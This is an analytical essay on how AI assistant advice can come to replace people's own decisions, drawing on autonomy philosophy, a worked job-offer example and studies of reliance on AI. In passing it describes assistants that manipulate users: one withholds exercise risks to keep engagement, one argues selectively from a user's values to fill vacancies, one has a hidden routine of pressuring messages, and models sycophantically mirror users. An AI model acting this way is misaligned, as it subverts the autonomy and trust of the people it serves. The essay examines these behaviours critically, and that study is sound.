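# Will substitution by AI systems: when advice takes the place of a person's own choice

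## What does it mean for an AI system to substitute its will for a person's?

An AI system substitutes its will for a person's when its judgement in effect settles a decision that belongs to that person, even if the person gives the final approval by signing a form or pressing "send". This is a working definition, because the term "will substitution" has no settled use in the literature. Philosophers and lawyers have described parts of this phenomenon under other names, including paternalism, deference and loss of autonomy.

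The question arises mostly with assistants that people talk to in ordinary language. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. They think people may come to rely on such assistants even when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. An assistant can therefore affect a decision both by answering a question about what to do and by taking the action itself.

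### Decisions of a person and decisions about a person

Suppose a firm in another city offers a woman named Ruth a job. She has the authority to decide whether to take it, even though her choice will affect her employer, her friends and her father, who lives ten minutes away. A decision can belong to one person even when others have a stake in it and may speak up.

The subject here is only decisions that belong to a person, like Ruth's, and not decisions that others make about a person. When a bank uses a scoring system to decide whether an applicant gets a loan, it makes a decision about him that was never his to make. He can complain that the bank got it wrong, treated him unfairly or would not explain itself, but not that somebody else made his choice for him. The two kinds of decision often occur together, as when an applicant decides whether to ask for a loan and the bank then decides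 whether to lend.

A remedy for one kind of decision may not help with the other. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, discuss the complaint that scoring systems fail to treat people as individuals because they judge each person by statistics about a group. They answer that a system can generalise and still treat someone as an individual, so long as its information captures the morally important facts about that person in enough detail. That may satisfy the loan applicant, but it would not help Ruth, because a system with very detailed information about her could still make her decision for her.

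Ruth is also an adult with full mental capacity, unlike the patients in *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, a Hastings Center Report essay about chatbots that people authorise to make medical decisions for them once they lose capacity.

### Will and judgement

A judgement here is a belief about which option is best. The will is a person's capacity to settle what to do and to commit to it. People usually choose what they judge best, so the two are easy to confuse. But Ruth may conclude on Monday that she ought to take a job, have nothing left to find out, and still not have answered the firm on Friday because she hasn't settled whether to take it. Or, with an hour left before the deadline and no idea which option is better, she may say yes and mean it.

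Philosophers disagree about how sharply will can be distinguished from judgement. Jonathan Quong argues that people sometimes interfere with someone because they think that person lacks willpower, rather than good judgement. Cholbi (2016) disputes this in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, doubting that a lack of willpower differs from a failure of judgement. If he is right, the distinction is less clear than the example of Ruth suggests.

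The distinction is still useful for thinking about assistants, because an assistant can supply a judgement without supporting a person's resolve, or the reverse. An assistant that tells Ruth "Take the job" gives her a judgement, but she still has to commit to taking it. A program that blocks betting sites at its user's request supports the user's resolve without changing their judgement about gambling.

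One objection to the phrase "its will" is that an AI system may not have one. Under European law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting*, an AI agent has no will of its own and is a means of expressing somebody's will, or of failing to express it. The working definition still applies, because the system's verdict takes the place of Ruth's own decision whether or not the system has a will.

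We can also ask what assistants ought to be like without treating them as moral agents. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to clocks. A clock ought to show the right time, but the duty to make sure it does belongs to the people who make and sell clocks. Similarly, they argue, AI systems ought to be systems that do not obstruct human autonomy, and the corresponding duties fall on designers, sellers, users and legislators.

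### Advice and its neighbours

Several ordinary words describe how one party affects another's decision. A man deciding whether to have an operation on his bad knee can illustrate most of them.

A friend who is a nurse tells him how long recovery tends to take and says that she would try physiotherapy first. This is advice, meaning information, reasons or a recommendation offered to someone who still has to decide. Later he chooses the operation and tells the clinic's booking assistant to fix any date in March. This is delegation, because he knowingly authorises another to decide for him within limits he has set. If he had instead agreed to the operation because the surgeon favoured it, without weighing the surgeon's reasons, he would have deferred. To defer is to adopt another's judgement because it is theirs. Deference can be reasonable, since hardly any patient has his own view on where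 the surgeon should cut.

Delegation and deference are things a person does, while persuasion, manipulation and coercion are done to them by someone or something else. Rational persuasion appeals to a person's reason, whereas manipulation typically bypasses it. In Gabriel and colleagues' example of rational persuasion, an assistant gets a user to exercise by pointing out the benefits for the heart. Their example of manipulation is a fitness assistant, trained to keep people using it, that withholds information about the risks of too much exercise or plays on a user's worries about his body.

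Coercion changes a person's options so that he has no acceptable alternative, but it doesn't interfere with his reasoning. An employer who tells a worker to have an operation or lose his job coerces him. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that a music service doesn't coerce a listener by recommending a song, because the listener can ignore the recommendation.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Laitinen and Sahlgren draw on a definition by Daniel Susser and colleagues in which manipulation always involves hidden influence. Gabriel and colleagues treat secrecy as a common feature of manipulation but don't require it. They also allow that deception, which aims to create a false belief, may be a form of manipulation.

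Will substitution can involve any of these, but it can also happen without pressure or trickery. Gabriel and colleagues describe users who might hand their decisions over entirely to an assistant they trust, and hold that this undermines the users' autonomy even if neither the assistant nor its developers intended to manipulate them. In such a case, the substitution happens mostly through the person's own actions. She may adopt an AI output with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, or act on value judgements that are not really hers, which is part of what Sharma and colleagues call situational disempowerment.

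### Autonomy, authenticity and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the conditions philosophers have proposed for it into two families. Competency conditions concern whether a person can think rationally, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are in some sense her own.

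On the usual distinction, freedom concerns whether a person can act as she wants, while autonomy concerns where her wants come from. Ruth may be free to refuse the job and still lack autonomy if somebody planted her wish to take it.

Authenticity is the fit between a person's judgement or action and the values they hold on reflection. In Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a person acts autonomously only if she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes fails this test when he gives in to the craving. Critics reply that the wish about which desire to act on might also come from manipulation, so it would need its own test, and so on without end. Frankfurt's defenders have added conditions about how the person reflects and how she acquired her desires.

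The working definition of authenticity has the same difficulty. If Ruth has talked to the same assistant every day for two years, it may have helped form the values she now uses to check its advice.

Autonomy and authenticity can also diverge. An assistant with enough information about Ruth might pick the option that best fits her values, but she would not have made the choice herself. She might also turn the job down on her own, in a bad mood, against everything she cares about. Laitinen and Sahlgren, who follow Kant on this point, count acting on a whim as a failure of autonomy, along with blind obedience to authority. Keeping assistants out of a decision therefore does not guarantee that the person governs it.

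The standard for counting a decision as a person's own should not be very high, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of autonomy that perhaps nobody reaches. If a decision counted as Ruth's only when she reasoned flawlessly and free of all influence, she would make few decisions of her own that an AI system could replace.

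Cases of will substitution also vary in how much is at stake. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow Charles Taylor's example that having to stop at a red light hardly affects a person's autonomy, while a restriction on her religion affects it seriously. An assistant that in effect decides which film Ruth watches tonight fits the definition of will substitution just as well as one that decides which city she lives in, but only the choice of city is likely to trouble anyone.

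Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* proposes three conditions for it: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will do the person good. A doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress meets all three.

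Cholbi defends what he calls the rational will view, on which paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for that of the person they mean to help. This is probably the closest view in philosophy to the working definition of will substitution. But Cholbi's paternalist means well and believes herself the more competent of the two, at least in the matter at hand, and will substitution requires neither. An assistant that its developers have tuned to keep Ruth chatting may settle her decision with no regard for her good. Paternalism also requires that the person has not consented, whereas Ruth may have asked the assistant to decide for her.

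### One job offer, five versions

The new job would pay Ruth a fifth more than her present one, but it would put her four hours by train from her seventy-eight-year-old father and most of her friends. In each version below, she uses an AI assistant and ends up with the job, but the way this happens differs.

- **(a)** The assistant lists facts: rents in both cities, train fares, the notice period in her contract. She thinks it over and accepts.
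- **(b)** The assistant asks what matters to her, for instance how often she wants to see her father and what she has liked about past jobs. It offers no opinion. She answers, finds that she wants to go, and accepts.
- **(c)** The assistant recommends that she take the job and gives its reasons: her present post leads nowhere, and she has twice described herself as bored. She accepts.
- **(d)** The assistant gives a verdict, "take it", and attaches a letter of resignation. She sends the letter unread.
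- **(e)** Months earlier Ruth gave the assistant a standing instruction to accept any permanent post that pays at least a fifth more and lies on a direct train line to her father. The offer arrives, the assistant accepts it, and she learns of this in the evening.

The first three versions are forms of advice. Version (d) looks like deference, although Ruth makes the final choice by pressing "send" herself. Version (e) looks like delegation. Tech Policy Press explains that under European law, an agent's acceptance binds the user only within the authority the user has granted, with some allowance for authority that the agent merely appeared to have. That rule determines whether Ruth has a contract, but it doesn't determine whose decision it was.

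The labels are incomplete, because each version can leave out facts that would change how we judge it. In (a) the assistant had to choose which facts to list, and it may have left out that the new firm is laying people off. Cholbi counts withholding information from someone for her own benefit as paternalism, even when she deliberates just as she would have anyway. In (c) Ruth may have studied the reasons and tested them against what she knows of herself, or she may have stopped reading after the first line. In (e) she may have worked out the conditions herself over several months, or she may have accepted the assistant's proposals without much thought.

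## When does advice stop being help and become a replacement of choice?

The five versions of Ruth's job offer are a rough test for any proposed line between help and replacement. Few people would worry about the facts in (a) or the questions in (b), and few would say that she made the decision in (d), where she sends the letter unread. The recommendation in (c) and the standing instruction in (e) could be help or replacement, depending on how much thought she gave to the reasons or the conditions.

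Five tests seem worth trying. Each makes the decision Ruth's if a single condition holds:

1. She gives the final word.
2. She has assessed the reasons.
3. The outcome fits her values.
4. She would have chosen the same even if the system had recommended against her values.
5. She would endorse, on reflection, the way the decision came about.

The table sets the answers these tests give beside the rough standard.

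| | (a) facts | (b) questions | (c) recommendation | (d) unread letter | (e) standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough standard | hers | hers | hers if she weighed the reasons | replaced | hers if she set the conditions |
| Final word | hers | hers | hers | hers | replaced |
| Reasons | hers | hers | hers if she weighed them | replaced | replaced, unless her reasons for the rule count |
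| Fit | same answer in all five | same | same | same | same |
| Opposite advice | no recommendation to reverse | no recommendation to reverse | hers if opposite advice would have left her unmoved | replaced | hers, since her rule settled it |
| Endorsement | depends on Ruth | depends on Ruth | depends on Ruth | depends on Ruth | depends on Ruth |

### The final word

Institutions like the final-word test because it is easy to check. But it wrongly counts the choice in (d) as Ruth's because she presses "send", and it wrongly counts the choice in (e) as not hers when she wrote the conditions herself. Someone who tells a broker to buy a share if it falls below ten pounds has made a decision, even though the broker places the order.

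There is a deeper problem, which benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, describes from experience of building AI tools in government, where the rules forbid delegating decisions to AI. The steps before a final decision fix its scope. When a government consults the public on a proposed law, software can sort thousands of replies into themes, and officials then decide on the basis of the themes. Picking out the important themes is itself a judgement of value, and different themes might have made different policies look reasonable. (A different outcome alone would prove little, as benjosaur adds, because different officials would also have reached different conclusions.)

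Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant to look for work. It goes through forty vacancies and shows her one. She thinks about it for a week, talks to her father and accepts. She decided whether to take the job, but the assistant had already ruled out the other thirty-nine.

### Assessing the reasons

A natural fix is to ask whether Ruth weighed the reasons as well as giving the answer. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe an autonomous will as one that chooses freely, for reasons the person can understand and endorse, without a history of manipulation. This question handles (d) well and separates the careful Ruth from the hasty one in (c).

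Having to assess every reason behind a decision is too strict as a general requirement. The man with the bad knee has no view on where the surgeon should cut, and Ruth takes most of what she knows about train timetables and employment contracts on trust. If she had to assess every reason, hardly any decision would be hers. She presumably needs to assess only some of them, most plausibly those that bear on what she cares about.

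Even then the test can be too easy to pass, because an adviser can often find reasons in a person's own values for either option. For example, in an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option.

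One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. The researchers assumed that participants who ranked caring for others above achievement would favour the party. The contrary adviser told these participants to stay at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means keeping up the friendship without overextending oneself. Asked which adviser they would want to consult, participants chose the contrary one 40% of the time, the fully matching one 31%, and the one that gave reasons foreign to their values 29%.

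That preference may be healthy, since people often want advice to hear the other side. Park and colleagues measured whom people would ask, not whether anyone reconsidered a decision. But the replies provide a counterexample to the reasons test. An assistant that its developers had tuned to fill vacancies could tell Ruth that her devotion to her father is why she should go, since the higher salary will one day pay for his care. She could weigh that argument carefully and find it good without ever hearing the equally good argument for staying.

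### Fit with her values

Ruth ends up with the same job in all five versions, so a test based only on whether the outcome fits her values must give the same result each time. If the job suits her, the unread letter counts as her own decision. If it doesn't, version (b) doesn't count as her own decision, even though she thought the matter through.

The fit can also be an accident. The assistant might recommend the job because the employer pays for placements, and the job might happen to be perfect for her even though her values played no part in the recommendation.

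People don't seem to let an adviser act for them just because it matches their values, either. In a later part of the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants considered six new tasks, including an apology and a conflict with someone close. They could pick any of the three advisers or none. One of the three was always built to match their values on both counts. Participants picked none 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult, but 38% of the time when choosing whom to let act for them on the same tasks. The tasks were hypothetical and participants could not see how the advisers would handle them, so some may have doubted the advisers' competence.

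*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) defines disempowerment in a way that depends on whether a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions are authentic. How well advice fits the person's own values matters under this definition because fit measures authenticity. Yet even the paper's coding scheme separates replies that direct users back to their own values from replies that leave the decision with them.

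### If the system had recommended the opposite

If Ruth's choice changes with whatever the assistant recommends, the assistant controls it. Test 4 is based on this idea, which works well for (d). Ruth sent the attached letter unread, and she would presumably have done the same if it had turned the job down.

It works less well for people who listen. Suppose that in (c) Ruth studied the reasons, and that an equally good argument for staying would have persuaded her to stay. Her choice then depends on what the assistant recommended, but the same is true of anyone who takes a wise friend's advice seriously. In (a) there is no recommendation to reverse. We could reverse the facts instead, but then her choice ought to change.

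The test also misses decisions that Ruth's values leave open. She might refuse any job too far from her father, but take whichever of the remaining jobs the assistant recommends. She passes the test because she would have resisted advice that went against her values, but the assistant has in effect chosen the city she lives in.

Harry Frankfurt used counterexamples to argue against the principle that a person is morally responsible only if he could have done otherwise. As the philosopher Greenspan recounts, Frankfurt imagined people who act on a decision made for their own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same act anyway.

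With a small change, they count against test 4 as well. Ruth decides on Thursday, alone and for her own reasons, and never opens the assistant's message. Unknown to her, the assistant contains a routine that would have started if it had recommended refusing. The routine would have sent her weeks of messages about her father's health, which would have worn her down until she refused. It never ran. She would have chosen differently if the assistant had recommended the opposite, yet her actual choice is as much her own as anyone's. What she would have done is good evidence about why she chose, but it can mislead, as it does here.

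### Endorsing the way the decision came about

Perhaps we should ask Ruth. On Frankfurt's account, which the smoker illustrated earlier, what matters is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, and that later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin applied the idea directly to autonomy. His *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and assimilates them to himself. The way he comes to identify with them must also meet certain procedural constraints.

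Philosophers differ on what the endorsing attitude is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* contrast Frankfurt's early view, which appeals to a higher-order desire, with those of Gary Watson and Michael Bratman. Watson looks for a judgement that the action makes sense in terms of the person's values, and Bratman asks whether her motives conform to her policies. Bratman's view fits (e) well, because a standing instruction about which jobs to accept is a policy.

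Endorsement handles delegation and sensible deference better than the other tests do. The man with the bad knee can look back and approve of leaving the incision to the surgeon. Under this test, two people who do the same thing may also get different answers. If Ruth decides most things the way she decided in (d), and is glad of it, the unread letter counts as hers.

Some readers will accept that, but it is harder to accept when the person's approval is itself a product of the influence. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. He concludes that we should judge an interaction in advance. But that would wrongly count against ordinary learning, since Ruth at twenty might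 have rejected influences that she now has good reason to be grateful for.

Dworkin's procedural constraints are meant to deal with this problem. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two broad strategies, a structural one it associates with Frankfurt and Bratman and a procedural one it associates with Dworkin. If we consider only how Ruth's attitudes fit together today, we may miss two years of steady steering by an assistant, so we also have to ask how she came to have those attitudes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists what her reflection must be free from: internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

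This list is sensible, but it includes some of the things a test was supposed to detect, so to apply it we already need to know which influences are manipulative and which conditioning is unacceptable. Even meeting Dworkin's conditions may not be enough. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues this from cases that satisfy both identification and procedural independence. Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification but kept, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

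A practical difficulty is that people often don't know how they decide. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI assistants and then had a language model classify about 140,000 of their past messages. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Having the assistant make or approve a decision ranked fourth in the group's self-reports, but it was the most common use in their messages. After seeing the analysis, 25 said they used AI about the right amount, 23 more than they would like and 4 less.

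The sample is small, and Cheng and colleagues selected people who regularly used assistants for personal matters, so these numbers may not hold for users in general. But they suggest that Ruth's approval should count for much more after she has seen a record of her conversations than before. I would not give much weight to "I'm happy with how I decided" from someone who is mistaken about how she decided.

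### Why agreement proves little

Suppose Ruth and her AI assistant agree that she should take a job. She may have decided first and then heard the assistant repeat her view. They may have reached the same view separately from the same facts. Or she may have had no view until the assistant gave her one. We can't tell from their agreement alone which of these happened.

To separate influence from mere agreement, researchers record what a person thinks before the advice arrives. On numerical questions they can then calculate the weight of advice:

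weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say Ruth guesses she would spend £100 a month on trains to see her father. The assistant estimates £150, and she settles on £140. The weight of the advice is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8, so she moved four-fifths of the way towards it. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it outright.

If her first guess had also been £150, the formula would divide by zero and give no value. That is appropriate, because when the two agree from the start there is no movement to measure.

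The ratio is also misleading when the advice is close to the first guess. If the assistant had said £102 and Ruth had ended at £104, the weight would be 4/2 = 2, which would wrongly suggest strong influence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops rounds in which the advice and first guess are less than five units apart for one of its summaries, and clips the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. Its main estimate fits a single weight to all rounds by least squares, so each round's ratio counts in proportion to the square of the gap between advice and first guess. For Ruth's two guesses, the plain average of the ratios would be 1.4, while the fitted weight would be (50 × 40 + 2 × 4) / (50² + 2²), or about 0.80.

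Asking people what they think of the adviser cannot replace this measurement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a study in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

A high weight shows that advice influenced a person's decision, but it is often sensible to be influenced. Suppose Ruth answers yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether her contract obliges her to give three months' notice, correctly 60% of the time, and the system does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that Ruth's errors are independent of the system's.

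Of a hundred such questions, both will be right on about 54 (0.9 × 0.6) and both wrong on 4 (0.1 × 0.4). The system alone will be right on 36 (0.9 × 0.4), and Ruth alone on 6 (0.1 × 0.6). They disagree on 42 questions, and the system is right on 36 of those, so when they disagree, Ruth should think the probability that the system is right is 36/42, or about 86%.

Ruth would then do best to switch every time they disagree. This raises her accuracy from 60% to 90%, so an observer who saw her repeatedly abandon her own answer would be seeing reasonable behavior.

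With the same numbers, if Ruth and the system make independent errors and they agree, they are right with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 93%. But if the system merely repeats whatever Ruth believes, her chance of being right stays at 60%. This is a real possibility, since Cheng and colleagues cite research which found that language models excessively mirror and agree with users' preferences.

### When the question is what she values

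The calculation depended on the system being right 90% of the time, a figure that makes sense only if someone can check its past answers. Cheng and colleagues observe that most research on reliance concerns questions with checkable answers, where relying too much means following wrong ones. But no one can look up whether living near her father matters more to Ruth than better work.

Perhaps the right answer is whatever Ruth would say after long reflection, and a system with enough information about her could predict it. The calculation would then apply again, with the system forecasting Ruth's answer. But the only way to score the forecast is to ask her, and the system's advice may change what she says. If the system tells her every week that she is at heart a career person and she comes to believe it, its score will improve because it influenced her answer rather than predicted it.

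When Ruth concludes that her father comes first, she is partly deciding to put him first, so her answer isn't quite a forecast either. An AI system may have excellent evidence about what she will decide without taking any part in the decision.

Advice can still help with questions of value, sometimes in ways that the weight of advice doesn't measure. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they had preferred beforehand. Ruth may read "take the job", feel disappointed, and realise that she wants to stay. If she was already leaning towards staying, the advice has helped her decide even though she has not moved towards it.

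Most real decisions mix both kinds of question. Ruth could sensibly take the assistant's word about rents and notice periods but not about fathers, though the two kinds are not always easy to separate. For example, whether "Your current job leads nowhere" is true depends partly on where she wants to go, even though it sounds like a fact about the firm.

### Who is the author of the decision?

*Situating Vulnerability*, a paper by researchers in China (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), describes five kinds of situation in which an assistant that addresses users in a warm and caring voice can do harm. One is the autonomy situation, in which a person's decision-making is impaired, under pressure or at risk of being replaced. Here the paper's central concern is whether the decision is the user's own, not whether it is accurate.

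They distinguish two ways in which it can cease to be so. One is hidden influence, which they call "stealth influence". The assistant states no falsehood, but it frames and orders the options, presents one of them as the caring choice, and gently repeats it until the user takes it for her own idea. She doesn't defend herself because she doesn't experience any pressure. The other is gradual substitution. Over months of use the assistant takes over things that the user used to do. She stops formulating her own reasons, stops putting up with indecision, and stops consulting people who might disagree. Each act of delegation is small, but together they transfer the deciding to the assistant. (Their "substitution" covers only this slow process, whereas will substitution as defined earlier can happen in either way.)

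This distinction helps explain why the five tests work poorly. Under hidden influence, Ruth makes the final decision, weighs the reasons she has, and may well approve of the result. Only a comparison with other advice or framing would reveal the influence, and she cannot repeat her week to make one. Gradual substitution is hard to see because each test examines one decision at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers apply freedom to particular acts and autonomy to a more global state of a person. If so, Ruth could still govern her life after handing over this job decision, but if she handed over a hundred trivial ones, she could slowly lose both the skill of deciding and the values she would have formed by using it.

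A user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied, and a user coerced by her partner may state her decision firmly, so from outside both appear to consent. Xu and colleagues conclude that surface consent is no evidence of autonomy. They look instead at how the user reached her decision: whether she had real alternatives, acted on her own reasons and could have disagreed. They recommend that an assistant in such a situation make alternatives visible, support the user's reasoning instead of supplying conclusions, and never treat agreement as authorisation.

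I find the diagnosis more convincing than the remedy. Asking whether disagreement was possible is better than asking whether Ruth agreed, and one could check this by reading her conversations. But an assistant that supplied no conclusions could not produce version (c), even if Ruth weighed its reasons carefully. Xu and colleagues limit this problem by confining their requirements to situations of risk. However, one of the cues they list for such a situation is that a user delegates a consequential choice, and Ruth does that in (e) even if she spent months on the conditions. The proposal also rests on philosophical argument, not on tests of assistants, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it requires more than current systems reliably deliver.

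### Does the distinction rest on a mistake?

All of this assumes that influencing a person's choice is different from replacing it. Byrnes doubts that it is, when examined closely. He is looking for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a future AI system's motives, and he suspects that none exists.

His argument begins with how people ordinarily think about the will. We picture a self whose wants cause its actions, and we assume nothing causes those wants. On this picture, a person is manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the pressing back to Bob.

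But human wants have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes a person want food, and upbringing, circumstances and conversation shape our other wants. If no chain of causes stops at Ahmed's will, then asking whether it stops at his or at Bob's assumes something false. Byrnes adds that we tend to call an interaction "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't.

He then considers possible replacements for the intuitive picture. One is to compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want, as the list of facts in (a) might change what Ruth wants. Another is to compare her conclusions with those she would reach given unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he is unsure that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't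 know how to train a system to aim at it. A third is to require the AI to have no preference about what she ends up wanting. He grants that this comes close to our intuitions, but a good teacher cares whether the pupil understands, and what people understand affects what they want.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that a workable notion of non-manipulation must exist. The commenter reasons that a mind that solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones has to keep its parts from hijacking one another's goals, so any capable mind must have found a way to do this. The commenter admits that this argument doesn't show what the notion would be. Byrnes replies that human minds are not made of separate parts in this sense, and that a person working on a smaller goal keeps the larger one in the background.

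A simpler reply is that a vague distinction can still have clear cases. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but noon is clearly not night. The clear cases here don't seem to require an uncaused will. Everything Ruth does in (b) has causes, including the assistant's questions, but she chooses by comparing the two lives herself, and she would have chosen differently if she had found out that the new firm was laying people off. In (d), nothing she believes about the terms of the letter affects what she sends. Someone who could perfectly predict what she does in both cases could still tell them apart by this difference.

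Byrnes anticipates part of this. He compares the intuitive picture to the illusion that the moon follows a person walking at night. A NASA engineer can share that illusion without harm because she calculates orbits with a different model. He fears that an advanced AI would likewise plan with an accurate model of people that has no place for the notion of manipulation, so the notion would not restrain it. He notes that people who become good at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership.

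If Byrnes is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a very capable system safe by giving it a dislike of manipulation. It is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know whether Ruth made her own decision, because a rough distinction still works in clear cases. Byrnes's point about approval matters most in unclear cases, such as one where Ruth read half of the reasons in (c) and skimmed the rest. We are likely to call that good advice if she loves the new city, and something worse if she is miserable there. It would be better to judge the advice before we know how the move turned out.

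## How often does AI advice displace people's own judgement?

No one has directly counted how often AI systems settle decisions that belong to people. Researchers have measured how often people adopt an assistant's wrong answers, how far advice moves their moral judgements, and how often they hand over personal decisions in recorded conversations. The experiments show large effects, mostly on artificial questions. In the recorded conversations, people rarely hand over their decisions in an extreme way, but weaker signs of it are much more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software.

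### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses in advance.

The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven short puzzles. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

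Participants with access to AI had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each puzzle. They could consult it as much as they liked or not at all, and they typed their own final answers. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

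The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the assistant replaced a better judgement. Its wrong answers were ones that people are tempted to give anyway, and participants without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Participants consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles where it gave wrong answers, and accuracy across all those puzzles fell by 14.3 points. If we assume that the assistant made no difference to people who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by roughly 14.3 / 0.528, or 27 points, among those who did. So out of a hundred people who got a wrong answer from the assistant, about 80 adopted it, but on balance only about 27 lost a right answer that they would have found alone. Many of the others would have made the same mistake without help, though some of them may also have skipped thinking the puzzle through.

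Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their self-rated confidence averaged 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants thirty seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the assistant. It didn't make people consult the assistant more often, and there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Among participants under time pressure who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the assistant was right, which made up for the lack of time, and 12.1% when it was wrong, which was even lower than without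 the assistant.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned twenty cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and adopted right advice slightly more often. People can evidently check advice when they have a reason to and a way to notice mistakes, though these participants still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

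Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. This matters for personal decisions, where the stakes are often high but feedback comes late or never. Ruth, for example, cares a great deal about whether to take the job, but she won't find out that evening whether she chose well.

### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave interpret these results as cognitive surrender, in which the assistant's answer overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading (a term they take from Risko and Gilbert), in which a person gives a tool one well-defined task and keeps control of the reasoning. For example, a person is offloading when they use a calculator for the multiplication in a household budget but still decide what to multiply and whether the total makes sense.

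Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of trials, which were classified as surrender. In 19.7%, classified as offloading, they rejected the advice and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the advice but made a different mistake. When people were given money and feedback, the share of surrender fell to 57.9%.

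These labels rest on the final answer, which doesn't show how a person reached it. Someone who checked the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied it without reading. Since the wrong answers are ones that fool people even without AI, many of the 73.2% were probably honest mistakes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes a similar inference. It found that generative AI reduced what students retained from maths problems, and it attributes this to surrender because calculators had saved time without the same loss. That explanation is plausible, but a loss of learning doesn't show how the students were thinking either.

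Surrender can be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. The participants couldn't have known that about half of the answers were wrong, and in ordinary life an assistant that explains a puzzle confidently is usually right. The third experiment partly answers this objection, since people who got feedback could see which answers were wrong. But they each had the assistant for only six puzzles, which left little time to learn how far to trust it.

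More importantly, all of these were reasoning puzzles with correct answers, not choices about a person's life. We can say that the assistant misled someone because we know what the ball costs, but Ruth's choice has no such answer. She may defer less than these participants did, because she knows her father and the assistant doesn't. Or she may defer more, because the choice is painful and nothing will prove the advice wrong.

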